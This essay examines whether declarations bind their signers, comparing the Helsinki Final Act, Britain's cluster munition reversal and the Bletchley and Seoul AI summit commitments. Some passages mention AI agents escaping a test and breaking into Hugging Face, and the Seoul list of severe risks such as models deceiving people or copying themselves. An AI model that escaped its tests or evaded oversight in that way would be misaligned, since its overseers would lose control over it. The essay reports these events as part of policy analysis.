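Soviet leaders were franker in private. In December, after the French and Italian communist parties had criticised Soviet abuses, Andropov gave the Politburo a report that the National Security Archive (2016) has since published. He counted 860 political prisoners and said that between 1971 and 1974 the KGB had given 63,108 people "prophylactic" treatment, meaning a warning to stop. He estimated that hundreds of thousands more were hostile, and concluded that the state would have to go on jailing dissidents whatever foreigners thought.

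Yet the KGB made unusually few arrests of human rights activists in 1975 and 1976. The documents suggest that the leadership was worried about damaging détente, its policy of better relations with the West, and about embarrassing the Western communist parties. By 1977 détente was bringing fewer benefits and the movement looked more dangerous, so the leaders ordered a crackdown. In 1978 a Moscow court sentenced Orlov to seven years in labour camps and five in exile. This timing is equally consistent with the theory of entrapment and with the view that Moscow held back only while it expected something in return.

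Snyder (2009) writes in *Symbolic Politics and the Cold War* that the official review process looked secure after the Belgrade meeting of 1977 and 1978, with another review due in Madrid, but that repression made the outlook for the monitoring groups far bleaker. American activists founded Helsinki Watch, which later became Human Rights Watch, to help fill the gap this left, and it drew attention to individual victims.

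The Madrid meeting lasted from 1980 to 1983 and the Vienna meeting from 1986 to January 1989. Because governments had agreed to review implementation, Western delegates could raise the treatment of dissidents without having to argue again over whether they had the right to. They could draw on regular compliance reports from Western embassies and on the work of an American commission on Helsinki, which Representative Millicent Fenwick had led the effort to create in 1976. Its members came from both houses of Congress and three government departments. In Vienna, governments let non-governmental organisations attend the official discussions, and the closing document set up a procedure for governments to raise individual cases with one another.

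### Gorbachev, the economy and the reply

Soviet repression is the obvious objection to any claim that the Helsinki Final Act worked. The state arrested or exiled all the founding members of the Moscow Helsinki Group, and arrests peaked in 1983. In 1985, ten years after the Act was signed, the CIA concluded that the Soviet authorities had effectively repressed open human rights activity, so the Act would have looked like an empty promise at the time.

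Conduct improved only after Mikhail Gorbachev took power that year, and there are other explanations for what he did. The economy was stagnating, the arms race was expensive and the Soviet Union had taken on too much abroad. Snyder (2011), in the introduction to *Human Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War*, acknowledges that most historians have favoured such explanations.

In *The Helsinki Effect*, Thomas (2001) nevertheless argues that the Helsinki norms contributed directly to the end of communist rule by changing the East-West agenda and giving opposition groups a common platform. Snyder puts more weight on the activists, arguing that the network that grew up around the Final Act influenced governments on both sides and contributed significantly to the end of the Cold War.

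Their accounts are compatible with the economic one. A failing economy gave Gorbachev a reason to seek better relations with the West, but it doesn't explain why Western governments expected him to free prisoners in return. They had been raising such cases for a decade in meetings that the Soviet Union had agreed to attend. In 1986 Gorbachev's government sent Orlov to the United States as part of the settlement of a spy scandal before a summit with Reagan. Reagan, who had condemned the signing of the Final Act in 1975, received Orlov at the White House.

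In 1990 the Supreme Court of the Russian republic annulled Orlov's conviction. It found that his letters had criticised officials for failing to comply with specific points of international human rights agreements, which was not a crime. The court thereby accepted the argument the Moscow group had made in 1976. Matlock had heard the early Soviet denials and later received the CIA's gloomy assessment, but he came to think that the Helsinki commitments were the basis first for opposition movements and then for real changes in practice (quoted in Richmond 2014).

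All this is good evidence that Helsinki shaped which changes Gorbachev made, but much weaker evidence that he would not have reformed without it. The case also isn't an independent test of the spiral model, because Thomas wrote the chapter on Poland and Czechoslovakia in *The Power of Human Rights*.

The Soviet Union sought the Helsinki Final Act for its own reasons, but its acceptance of the human rights provisions was an easy concession to pressure, since Western governments demanded them and they carried no penalty. Dissidents and foreign governments quoted those provisions against the Soviet government. It answered in the Act's own terms, claiming that it already complied and appealing to non-intervention, another principle in the same text.

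Its conduct is harder to score. It became more repressive for most of the first decade, and its later improvement had other strong causes, so the answer is at most a partial yes. In Czechoslovakia the communist leaders never reformed enough to satisfy their critics. They lost power in 1989, and Václav Havel, one of the Charter's first three spokesmen, became president.

### Britain's "reliable" cluster munitions

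A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters many smaller explosives, called submunitions. Some fail to go off on landing and can kill people years later. In 2006 Israel fired large numbers of them into southern Lebanon. Norway was frustrated with arms talks in Geneva, which could act only by consensus, and invited willing states to negotiate separately. In Oslo in February 2007, Britain and most of the other governments present declared that they would conclude a treaty by the end of 2008 banning cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians".

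The phrase left room for evasion, since a government could say that its own weapons caused only acceptable harm. Britain had withdrawn two older types that could not destroy or deactivate themselves if they failed to explode. It kept two others, the M-73, which helicopters fire in rockets, and the M-85, an artillery submunition with a self-destruct device. If the device worked, an M-85 would rarely remain dangerous, and the government could support the Oslo declaration without giving up the weapon.

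That defence depended on a fact that others could check. At a meeting of experts in Montreux in April 2007, the Norwegian defence scientist Ove Dullum reported that more than 5 percent of the M-85s Israel had fired in Lebanon had probably failed to explode, which clearly conflicted with Norway's own tests. Borrie (2009) recounts in *Unacceptable Harm* that governments with large stockpiles could offer little except flat denial. Pressed on why Switzerland trusted its M-85s, a Swiss official eventually admitted that it was because they had been assembled in Switzerland. Asked why nobody tested the weapons in more realistic conditions, Dullum replied that doing so regularly would leave Norway with a big unexploded-bomb problem.

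Borrie is unusually well informed but not detached. He attended many of the negotiations, and Norway, the main sponsor of the ban, paid for his research.

By the time governments met in Dublin in May 2008 to agree the treaty, its supporters had also shifted the burden of proof. The draft defined cluster munitions broadly, so any government that wanted to keep a weapon had to argue for an exception. Don MacKay, the New Zealand ambassador who chaired the talks on the definition, asked the defenders of each exception how it would affect civilians. He did so in open sessions, with campaigners and the Red Cross in the room and a former British army bomb disposal expert to assess the technical claims. Whenever the talks drifted, he returned to the words of the Oslo declaration. He also asked supporters of a total ban what harm they could show from the weapons they refused to exempt.

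### The reversal at Dublin

Gordon Brown's government was also in trouble at home. Campaigners had commissioned an opinion poll and told their political contacts that walking out of the Dublin conference would be a public relations disaster. Labour was about to lose a by-election in Crewe and Nantwich, where it had a majority of 7,000. On the day the conference opened, *The Times* published a letter from several retired generals, including Michael Rose and Rupert Smith, urging Britain to give up its remaining stocks. The letter, which was the idea of Simon Conway of the charity Landmine Action, badly damaged the claim that the army needed the weapons.

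Two days later, Brown's spokesperson announced that he had told the negotiators to work for a ban on cluster bombs that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians", the phrase from Oslo. Brown had also asked the Ministry of Defence to ensure that the weapons Britain still held posed no risk to civilians, a very difficult standard to meet after Montreux. Landmine Action and Oxfam immediately welcomed the announcement and said they now expected Britain to give up the M-85 and the M-73.

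The next day MacKay completed a draft definition that exempted a weapon only if it contained fewer than ten submunitions and each one could find and attack a single target, destroy itself electronically if it failed, and deactivate itself if self-destruction failed too. The definition would make both British weapons illegal. On 28 May, Brown announced that Britain would support a ban on all cluster bombs, including those its forces still used. The conference adopted the treaty two days later.

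Margarita Petrova's 2016 article, *Rhetorical Entrapment and Normative Enticement*, traces this reversal, which its subtitle describes as a change from "spoiler" to "champion" of the ban. Both parts of the title fit, since Britain had run out of good answers and Brown could present the treaty as a humanitarian achievement at a time when he had few others. People who hold a government to its words may do better if they leave it a way to take credit.

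There are other reasons why Britain may have given way. If the generals were right, the M-85 was no great military loss. The final treaty also lets members operate alongside allies that have not joined, which removed much of the risk to Britain's alliance with the United States. And other governments gave up weapons too. France withdrew a cluster shell from service in connection with signing the treaty, so the pressure did not depend only on what Britain had said about its own stocks. Although these considerations made it easier for Britain to agree, British negotiators had defended the M-85 until May 2008. The change was in how hard it was to defend the weapon in public, since the weapons' military value did not collapse that month.

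Britain passes on all four questions. After pressure from campaigners, the government made a vague commitment at Oslo, and the campaigners later used the wording of that commitment against it. The prime minister's office replied in the same words, and the government then gave up weapons it had wanted to keep.

The change has also lasted. Britain ratified the convention in May 2010, and by December 2013 it had destroyed 190,828 cluster munitions containing 38.7 million submunitions, according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United Kingdom*. The treaty's deadline was 2018. A Labour government made the promise and a Conservative-led coalition finished carrying it out, without the change of regime that most of the human rights cases required.

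British governments have been less willing to judge others. Human Rights Watch (2021) reports that in 2015 Britain was one of four members to enter reservations when the rest condemned any use of cluster munitions by anyone. In March 2025, with a war in Europe, Verdirame, Grant and colleagues (2025) asked in *The Ottawa Treaty and Convention on Cluster Munitions* whether Britain could still safely remain in the treaty. That April, the United Kingdom's *Emerging challenges to the norm prohibiting cluster munitions* (2025), a statement to fellow members, reaffirmed that Britain was "fully committed".

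### What the cases had in common

In both cases, critics could point to something precise, though it was not always in the promise itself. "Unacceptable harm" was as vague as much of the language in AI declarations, and it became useful only because Britain tied it to the factual claim that a particular weapon was safe enough to keep. The Final Act was more specific about families and journalists than about rights in general, so dissidents turned to the Universal Declaration and the covenants for the latter. A vague declaration may therefore be more useful than it looks if signatories later explain in detail how they are meeting it.

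Both governments also faced monitors who had their own evidence and did not have to rely on what those governments chose to disclose. Soviet dissidents knew who was in prison, often because they had been there themselves. Mine clearers and scientists in Lebanon could examine M-85s that had failed.

Scheduled meetings provided occasions to present the evidence. The Helsinki signatories had agreed to hold the first review meeting before anyone knew how awkward it would be, and each meeting led to another. The Oslo declaration set a deadline, and governments met repeatedly in the fifteen months before Dublin, so an official who gave a poor answer at one conference could expect the same question at the next. Whether the UN's new bodies on AI will serve the same purpose depends partly on whether governments let them examine individual promises.

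Finally, each government cared about an audience that was listening. Brown's was British voters and newspapers, and Brezhnev's was Western governments and the communist parties of France and Italy. Brown's audience had far more power over him. Soviet leaders could ignore theirs, and did so when détente began to fail.

These four features are probably not enough by themselves. As with the original eleven countries, scholars already knew how these two cases ended when they chose to study them. Until 1985 the Soviet Union looked like a case in which all four were present and nothing improved. It also had much more to lose than Britain, which could scrap the M-85 without changing how it was governed. Soviet leaders believed, with some reason, that free speech would threaten their hold on power.

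## The Bletchley Declaration, November 2023

On 1 and 2 November 2023 the British government hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. On the first day, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, agreed to a joint statement. New Zealand joined them in October 2024.

### Beliefs and promises

The British government published the text as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Much of it sets out what the signers believe about AI, especially frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. They see a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and are particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also agree that the developers of these models have "a particularly strong responsibility"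 for making them safe.

This was a lot for rival governments to say together. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on AI at Cambridge, was heartened that countries from Kenya to the United States and China could agree on it (*Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, 2023). Such statements may also help critics later, since a government that has signed them will look foolish if it dismisses catastrophic risk as science fiction. But critics can't accuse a government of breaking these statements, because they express beliefs rather than promises.

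The signers "resolve" to work together on safe AI, intensify their cooperation on frontier risks, support an "internationally inclusive" network of scientific research, and keep up a global dialogue. They also adopt an agenda of studying the risks jointly and building "respective risk-based policies" at home. Even these commitments leave the signers wide discretion. The phrases "where appropriate" and "as appropriate" appear five times, policies may differ with "national circumstances", and the signers only encourage developers to be open about how they handle dangerous capabilities.

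An outsider could check very little of this. It would be possible to confirm that a research network existed or that a new testing office had staff and a budget, but not to say when a government had failed to intensify its cooperation. The text contains no deadline, no sum of money and no duty to report. The signers wrote that they looked forward to meeting again in 2024, and they did meet, but they never agreed to account there for what they had done in between, as the Helsinki signatories had agreed to do in Belgrade.

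A smaller group took up the more practical matter of testing new models. *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement Britain issued as chair on the second day, lists the group's members as ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. China was not part of the group.

### Why governments signed

Britain wanted to lead on AI safety. During the summit, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, announced money for new supercomputers and said this would help to "cement our place as a world-leader in AI safety". ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*, which quotes Donelan, called this the language of competition. By the time the summit closed, Britain's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) had called the declaration a "landmark agreement".

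The United States had already decided to do more than the declaration asked of it. President Biden had signed an executive order on 30 October that placed sweeping requirements on AI developers, and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, announced an American AI safety institute in the opening remarks. Some British commentators thought this detracted from the institute that Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, had just announced. Meyer (2023), in *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer*, was less sure, because the White House had said that the two institutes would collaborate.

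China probably wanted to be included in the talks. Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister of science and technology, told the summit that developing countries needed more say in governing AI, and called for an international mechanism with broad participation. Wu also wanted developers to release AI under open-source terms. The signers included support for building AI capacity in developing countries but left out open source. British officials presented China's attendance as a success but kept some distance from China. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, said it "might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions among like-minded countries.

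Smaller powers had less at stake in the event. Ed Husic, Australia's industry minister, said that signing showed Australia was committed to working with other countries (*Australia signs the Bletchley Declaration at AI Safety Summit*).

The declaration required little of the governments that signed it. Martha Bennett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that it would have no real effect on how governments regulated AI, and that the EU's planned AI Act, Biden's order and the G7's new code of conduct all had more substance. Meyer also found few firm commitments, but thought this was to be expected from a first compromise between rivals with different legal systems.

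This evidence consists of public statements and journalists' interpretations of them, so it cannot show what any government privately wanted. It is consistent with the view that governments sign declarations in return for other benefits. By the time the summit ended, Britain had gained standing as the convener, the United States an audience for its own policy, and China inclusion in the talks.

### A cheap text without an accuser

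The spiral model starts with a government that is violating a norm and a network that accuses it. No government at Bletchley was in that position, because in 2023 there was no settled norm on frontier AI to violate. Meyer noted that very few people had regarded the subject as a serious threat before that year.

Hundreds of researchers and industry leaders had called for action in May 2023, signing a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, quoted it to British ministers in a December 2025 debate (Parallel Parliament, 2025). But the signatories did not accuse any particular government, and Britain took up their cause instead of resisting it.

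That autumn, more than 100 organisations signed an open letter that called the British government's summit "a missed opportunity", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI*, and civil society groups complained that the organisers had shut them out. Critics objected to the guest list and to the neglect of people whom AI already affected. The sentences in the declaration that mention bias and privacy and give civil society a part in the work may be a concession.

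The United States was the signer most open to accusation, because most of the leading AI developers are American. Ó hÉigeartaigh read the clause about developers' special responsibility as also applying to the governments of the countries where they are based. But the United States had issued its own rules two days earlier, so it was unlikely to be signing to quiet its critics. People questioned China's motives more than its conduct.

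The answer to the first of the four questions is therefore no. Signing the text required little of governments, but no important signatory was using it to relieve pressure, and Britain had pushed for it. This makes the model's later phases less likely to follow. When the governments in Moscow and Santiago made concessions, people with grievances were ready to use them. At Bletchley, governments accepted a norm in principle before a comparable movement had formed to hold them to it.

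A government that has done nothing wrong can still be entrapped by its own words, as Western European leaders found when they were held to their Cold War promises of a united continent.

### The institutes lose the word "safety"

Britain's AI Safety Institute was the first state-backed organisation of its kind, according to the House of Commons Library (Rough, *AI safety*, 2026). It tests new models before and after release. IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy* quotes its original mission as minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". The British and American institutes are the most substantial outcomes of that week, but they aren't evidence that the declaration worked, because both governments had decided to create them before anyone signed.

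The network of institutes has a better claim. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who chaired one of the Bletchley roundtables, said in closing that every country should have such an institute and that they should work together. Governments agreed to this in Seoul the following May. Their *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) refers to both the Bletchley summit and its testing statement. The same ten countries and the EU backed both statements, so the network a Chinese scientist had argued for went ahead without China. Kenya later joined, but without one of the two leading AI powers, the network falls short of the "internationally inclusive" one the signers had promised.

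In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By January 2026 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its co-ordinator.

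The new names show that "safety" had become a less attractive word for these governments, but the British institute kept working. Baroness Lloyd, a technology minister, told the House of Lords that it had tested more than 30 models (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In June 2026 the government told peers that the institute was one of a handful of organisations with early access to Mythos and Fable, two models from the American developer Anthropic (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The institute has also outlasted Sunak's Conservative government, which founded it. In November 2026 the Labour prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave Sunak credit for it and called it "a global asset" (Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026).

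President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. The order had been most of what made the American signature look serious, but revoking it broke no clause of the declaration, because the signers had agreed that their approaches might differ.

The promise governments have most clearly kept is to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks. At Bletchley they backed a review of the science led by Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist. An interim version appeared for Seoul, and full editions of the *International AI Safety Report* followed in January 2025 and February 2026. Governments had to do little beyond nominating experts and, in Britain's case, providing staff, and none had to change a policy.

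The institutes examine companies' models, and Bengio's report reviews the evidence on what AI can do and how to make it safer. Nobody is assigned to check whether the 28 countries and the EU have done what they said they would. In the human rights cases, the monitors studied the governments themselves.

Their findings can still embarrass a government, much as the failed M-85s in Lebanon embarrassed Britain. On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute wrote to Burnham that, on the current course, AI capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to oversee and control them, though it stressed that it was highly uncertain about this. Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day, and the government published it, so critics of British policy can now quote the government's own experts. But those experts see unreleased models only when companies agree to show them.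 The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that the institute is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee it access.

### Britain's missing AI bill

A law giving the institute such access would have been an obvious way for Britain to carry out its Bletchley commitment to risk-based policies. Labour promised one in its 2024 election manifesto, in the form of "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After winning, it repeated the promise in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for legislation.

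No bill followed. Ministers delayed the planned legislation in early 2025, around the time Britain declined to sign the Paris summit declaration. Press reports attributed both decisions to a wish to stay close to the new American administration and avoid tariffs, but Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* questions this convenient explanation and looks for domestic reasons. The government renewed its commitment to a bill at London Tech Week that June, but by December Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, had all but confirmed that there would be none, according to Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025). The King's Speech of May 2026 did not include one (Jones, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*, 2026).

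Parliament passed one relevant law in 2026, the Crime and Policing Act. It lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harms from illegal AI-generated content. According to Rough, ministers had not used the power by October.

The pressure grew after July 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier model there. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a lawyer who thought this overstated the law, since copyright owners usually have to sue for damages and infringement is unlikely to be a crime. Within days Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary"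 (*Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, 2026).

In November the business committee counted ten gaps in Britain's framework. For example, the government has set no risk thresholds and has no power to stop a company from releasing a model. It could still claim to have kept its Bletchley promise, because ministers say that existing regulators deal with AI in their own sectors, and a government could call that a risk-based policy suited to national circumstances.

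### What critics quoted instead

Critics have had plenty of chances to use the declaration against Britain. In January 2026 the House of Lords debated whether the government should seek an international moratorium on superintelligence. Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, argued that the Bletchley summit had given Britain the convening power to lead on a moratorium, but she did not cite any promise that Britain had failed to keep.

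Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, did accuse the government of breaking a promise in that debate, but the promise was Labour's. He said the government had offered binding regulation in July 2024 and had since produced neither a consultation nor a draft. Lloyd did not defend the government's record or disown the promise, and replied that ministers were prepared to take further action but could not speculate about legislation before it was announced.

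Other critics made the same choice. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, complained that the government was more than a year old with "still no bill in sight" (City AM, *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy*). Mohamed opened the December 2025 debate by calling for an AI bill, and relied on expert warnings, recent incidents and the example of laws elsewhere. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan in September 2026 whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient, and based her argument on the Hugging Face attack (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Narayan mentioned Bletchley Park in his October speech to praise the wartime codebreakers.

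Campaigners in Australia came closest to making the kind of accusation that entrapment requires. Australians for AI Safety told Tim Ayres, on his first day as industry minister in May 2025, that his predecessor, Husic, had promised at Seoul to create a safety institute, and claimed that every other Seoul signatory had delivered (Journal of Cyber Policy, *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts*, 2025). Before that year's election, its coordinator, Greg Sadler, had warned that formally committing to specific actions and not following through set "a dangerous precedent". The government announced an Australian institute in November 2025.

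This may be a small success for entrapment, though the campaign also had other arguments. The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* stressed the influence Australia would gain abroad and the unusually high public worry at home. Australia had also signed the Bletchley Declaration, but the campaigners chose the more concrete promise of an institute, which the government either had or had not built.

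For Bletchley, the answer to the second question is a provisional no. Members of 28 national parliaments have had three years to quote the declaration, and someone may have done so in a debate that drew little notice. In Britain, though, the people with the best reason to quote it preferred to cite Labour's promise, which was more specific and came from the party in office. The third question, whether a signer answered in the declaration's own terms, doesn't arise without an accusation. If one came, a British minister could point to the institute and the network, as Lloyd did in January, and that would be a fair defence given the declaration's wording.

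No signer changed course because someone held it to the declaration, so the answer to the fourth question is also no. The declaration was not quite an empty promise, since it led to the network and the scientific report. The history of both looks more like the account of treaties in which governments write down what they already intend to do and then mostly do it.

Burnham now wants another agreement. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) proposes a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. Under its guardrails, humans would stay in control of AI, developers would report incidents quickly, and independent experts would check how developers manage the risks. Asked about an AI bill, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come first, and the government has set no timetable for a bill (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises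 international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). But the governments at Bletchley had already agreed on common principles and left each country to build its own policies, and an MP could quote that part of the declaration against Britain.

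## The Seoul statements and company commitments, May 2024

Britain and South Korea hosted the second AI summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. It produced promises that outsiders could check more easily than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. Two of them were due by the next summit, in France. Governments promised to work on thresholds at which a model's risks become severe, and companies promised to publish documents explaining how they manage such risks.

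### Three texts and their signers

The leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to the Seoul Declaration on the first day. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) records their support for their own "existing and ongoing efforts" to create or expand AI safety institutes. Governments could hardly break this commitment, because they were already doing the work it covers. The statement of intent on a network of institutes is an annex to the declaration.

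The next day, ministers from a wider group of 27 countries and the EU agreed to the Seoul Ministerial Statement. The group included India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. The ministers recognised their "role to establish frameworks for managing risks" from frontier models in their own jurisdictions. They named two kinds of ability that could make a model severely dangerous: helping non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies, academics and civil society "to identify thresholds" at which such risks would be severe without safeguards, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit.

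The third text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, is a set of promises by companies. The first sixteen signers were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. According to the news service MLex (2025), Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the French summit opened.

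Each company undertook to set risk thresholds and publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. The text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), includes a surprisingly strong commitment that "in the extreme" the companies would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. They also promised to report publicly what their models can do and to explain "how, if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in assessing the risks.

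No government promised to make its companies keep these commitments. The leaders' declaration only "note[s]" them.

### Why governments signed and China did not

The hosts gained the most. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, spoke of a "Bletchley Effect" and said that Britain would continue to play "the leading role on the global stage", according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul*. Her South Korean counterpart, Lee Jong-Ho, promoted low-power AI chips in his statement, presumably with his country's chip industry in mind. Developing countries got language on digital divides and on their own part in governing AI, and none of these gains, including the hosts', required anyone to change a law.

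The organisers made a small attempt at the kind of review that had mattered after Helsinki. According to the programme, published as the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), they would ask "a limited number of participants" to report on how they were fulfilling their Bletchley commitments. But the Seoul texts did not provide for a similar review of the new promises.

China sent officials to the ministers' session but did not join the agreement, as MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported. The British announcement stressed that China had taken part and did not explain why it had not joined. China probably did not object to AI declarations in general, because it had signed at Bletchley and, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) points out, later signed in Paris. It may have disliked the text, which went further into how governments should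 oversee developers at home, or the process, in which the leaders' session consisted of the United States and its partners. Brazil, which had also signed at Bletchley, did not join either. The Chinese company Zhipu AI did sign the company commitments, which its government had not endorsed.

### The missing thresholds

British officials described the ministers' promise in stronger terms than the ministers had used. They announced in a press release that countries had agreed "to develop shared risk thresholds", but in their statement the ministers had expressed only an ambition to develop proposals and hadn't said the thresholds would be shared. The next day a technology minister, Saqib Bhatti, told MPs that countries had agreed to set thresholds (Parallel Parliament, *AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). Campaigners against cluster munitions had used similar official descriptions to their advantage.

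Before the French summit, two think tanks called for the Seoul promises to be kept. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds* quoted the ministers' words about identifying thresholds and asked the summit to agree on shared ones. GovAI's *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* said the summits' credibility depended on keeping the promises made at Bletchley and Seoul. But GovAI most wanted progress reports on the company frameworks, the scientific report and the network of institutes, and did not include the governments' thresholds in that list.

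France shifted the summit's agenda from safety towards the adoption of AI, as CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account on the OECD's AI site, reports that participants who discussed thresholds there saw the choice of a threshold as a value judgement about how safe is safe enough, and warned against groupthink about which risks to cover. It concludes that the discussions "started this urgent process". If the process started in February 2025, the 27 governments had not finished their proposals before the summit. They do not appear to have published a joint proposal since.

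Industry has gone further. In May 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, published *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), which summarised what the association regarded as the current consensus on thresholds for biological risks. The work is useful, but the ministers had planned to do it together with companies.

The harshest criticism came from Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy. Its article *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* said that governments had promised concrete risk thresholds in Seoul and that the French summit "ignored them entirely". *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, objected that the programme left out any follow-up from the companies. Both articles blamed the summit and its hosts, but neither accused a particular government of failing to do what its minister had agreed to, which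 the second of the four questions requires.

Nobody did because twenty-seven governments and the EU made the threshold promise jointly, and none of them had a task of its own that it could be seen to neglect. A minister in Canberra or Nairobi could truthfully say that they had received no proposal to consider. By contrast, the Australians who campaigned for a safety institute had chosen a Seoul promise that only their own government could keep.

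For states, the answer to the first question is no, because the hosts had pushed for the texts and the other signers were not trying to quiet any particular critic. The answer to the second is provisionally no for the thresholds and yes for Australia's institute, since Australia's later decision to create it can count as an answer in the promise's own terms. That decision can also count as a partial yes on conduct.

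### Twelve frameworks

Companies had more reason than governments to feel pressure to sign. Two governments were asking them to sign, and some of the experts who welcomed the commitments expected laws to follow. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* quotes Yoshua Bengio as saying that a voluntary commitment would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the commitments would help lay the foundation for regulation.

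Signing changed little for three of the sixteen companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published detailed policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities. The commitments drew on those policies, so the three were asking their rivals to do what they already did. For the other thirteen, signing looks much more like a tactical concession, because they faced no penalty for missing the deadline and immediately had only to write a document. On a strict reading of the test, though, the existence of a deadline would count against this interpretation.

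Most of the companies wrote a policy. By March 2025, METR (2025) had counted nine more policies, for a total of twelve. Two came from the late joiners Magic and Nvidia, so ten of the original sixteen companies had published one. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed twelve in December 2025. It listed none from 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu, while IBM had only summarised its existing practices and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on devices. The six companies with nothing listed include all three Chinese signers, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) observes, and one each from France, the United Arab Emirates and the United States.

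This timing is the best evidence that the promise had an effect. Nine companies published in the ten months after Seoul, and none of the remaining companies did in the following nine months, once the deadline had passed. Some of the nine might have published anyway as their models improved, but it would be odd for so many to decide independently to publish just before the Paris summit and for no others to follow.

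The commitment also specified what a framework should contain, so publishing one did not necessarily fulfil it. The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, graded the original sixteen companies just after the deadline. Ten had not fully kept the promise, and six of those received an F. The best grade was a B-minus, for Anthropic. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, repeats the result as six companies that met the promise, four that partly met it and six that fell short. Jimmy Pham, who manages the Midas Project's programme, warned against letting companies profit from the reputation that safety promises bring without following through. Hathaway has the same worry about human rights treaties.

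Later that year the research organisation SaferAI scored the content of all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so standards that nobody in the industry can meet only partly explain the low scores.

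The thresholds were among the weakest parts. No company scored as high as 25 percent for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most used phrases like "may consider" for decisions as serious as pausing development. Several judged their own risks relative to competitors' risks, which could let them all lower their standards together. Seven of the twelve got no credit for internal audit.

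These scores rate what companies had written against SaferAI's own benchmark, which is stricter than the Seoul commitments, so they do not measure compliance with Seoul. What companies do may also be better or worse than what they wrote. However, Stelling and colleagues found revisions that weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification, which bears directly on the Seoul promise. The signers had agreed that their approaches might change, but had also promised to explain the reasons publicly. A critic could quote that promise against any company that relaxes its framework without explanation.

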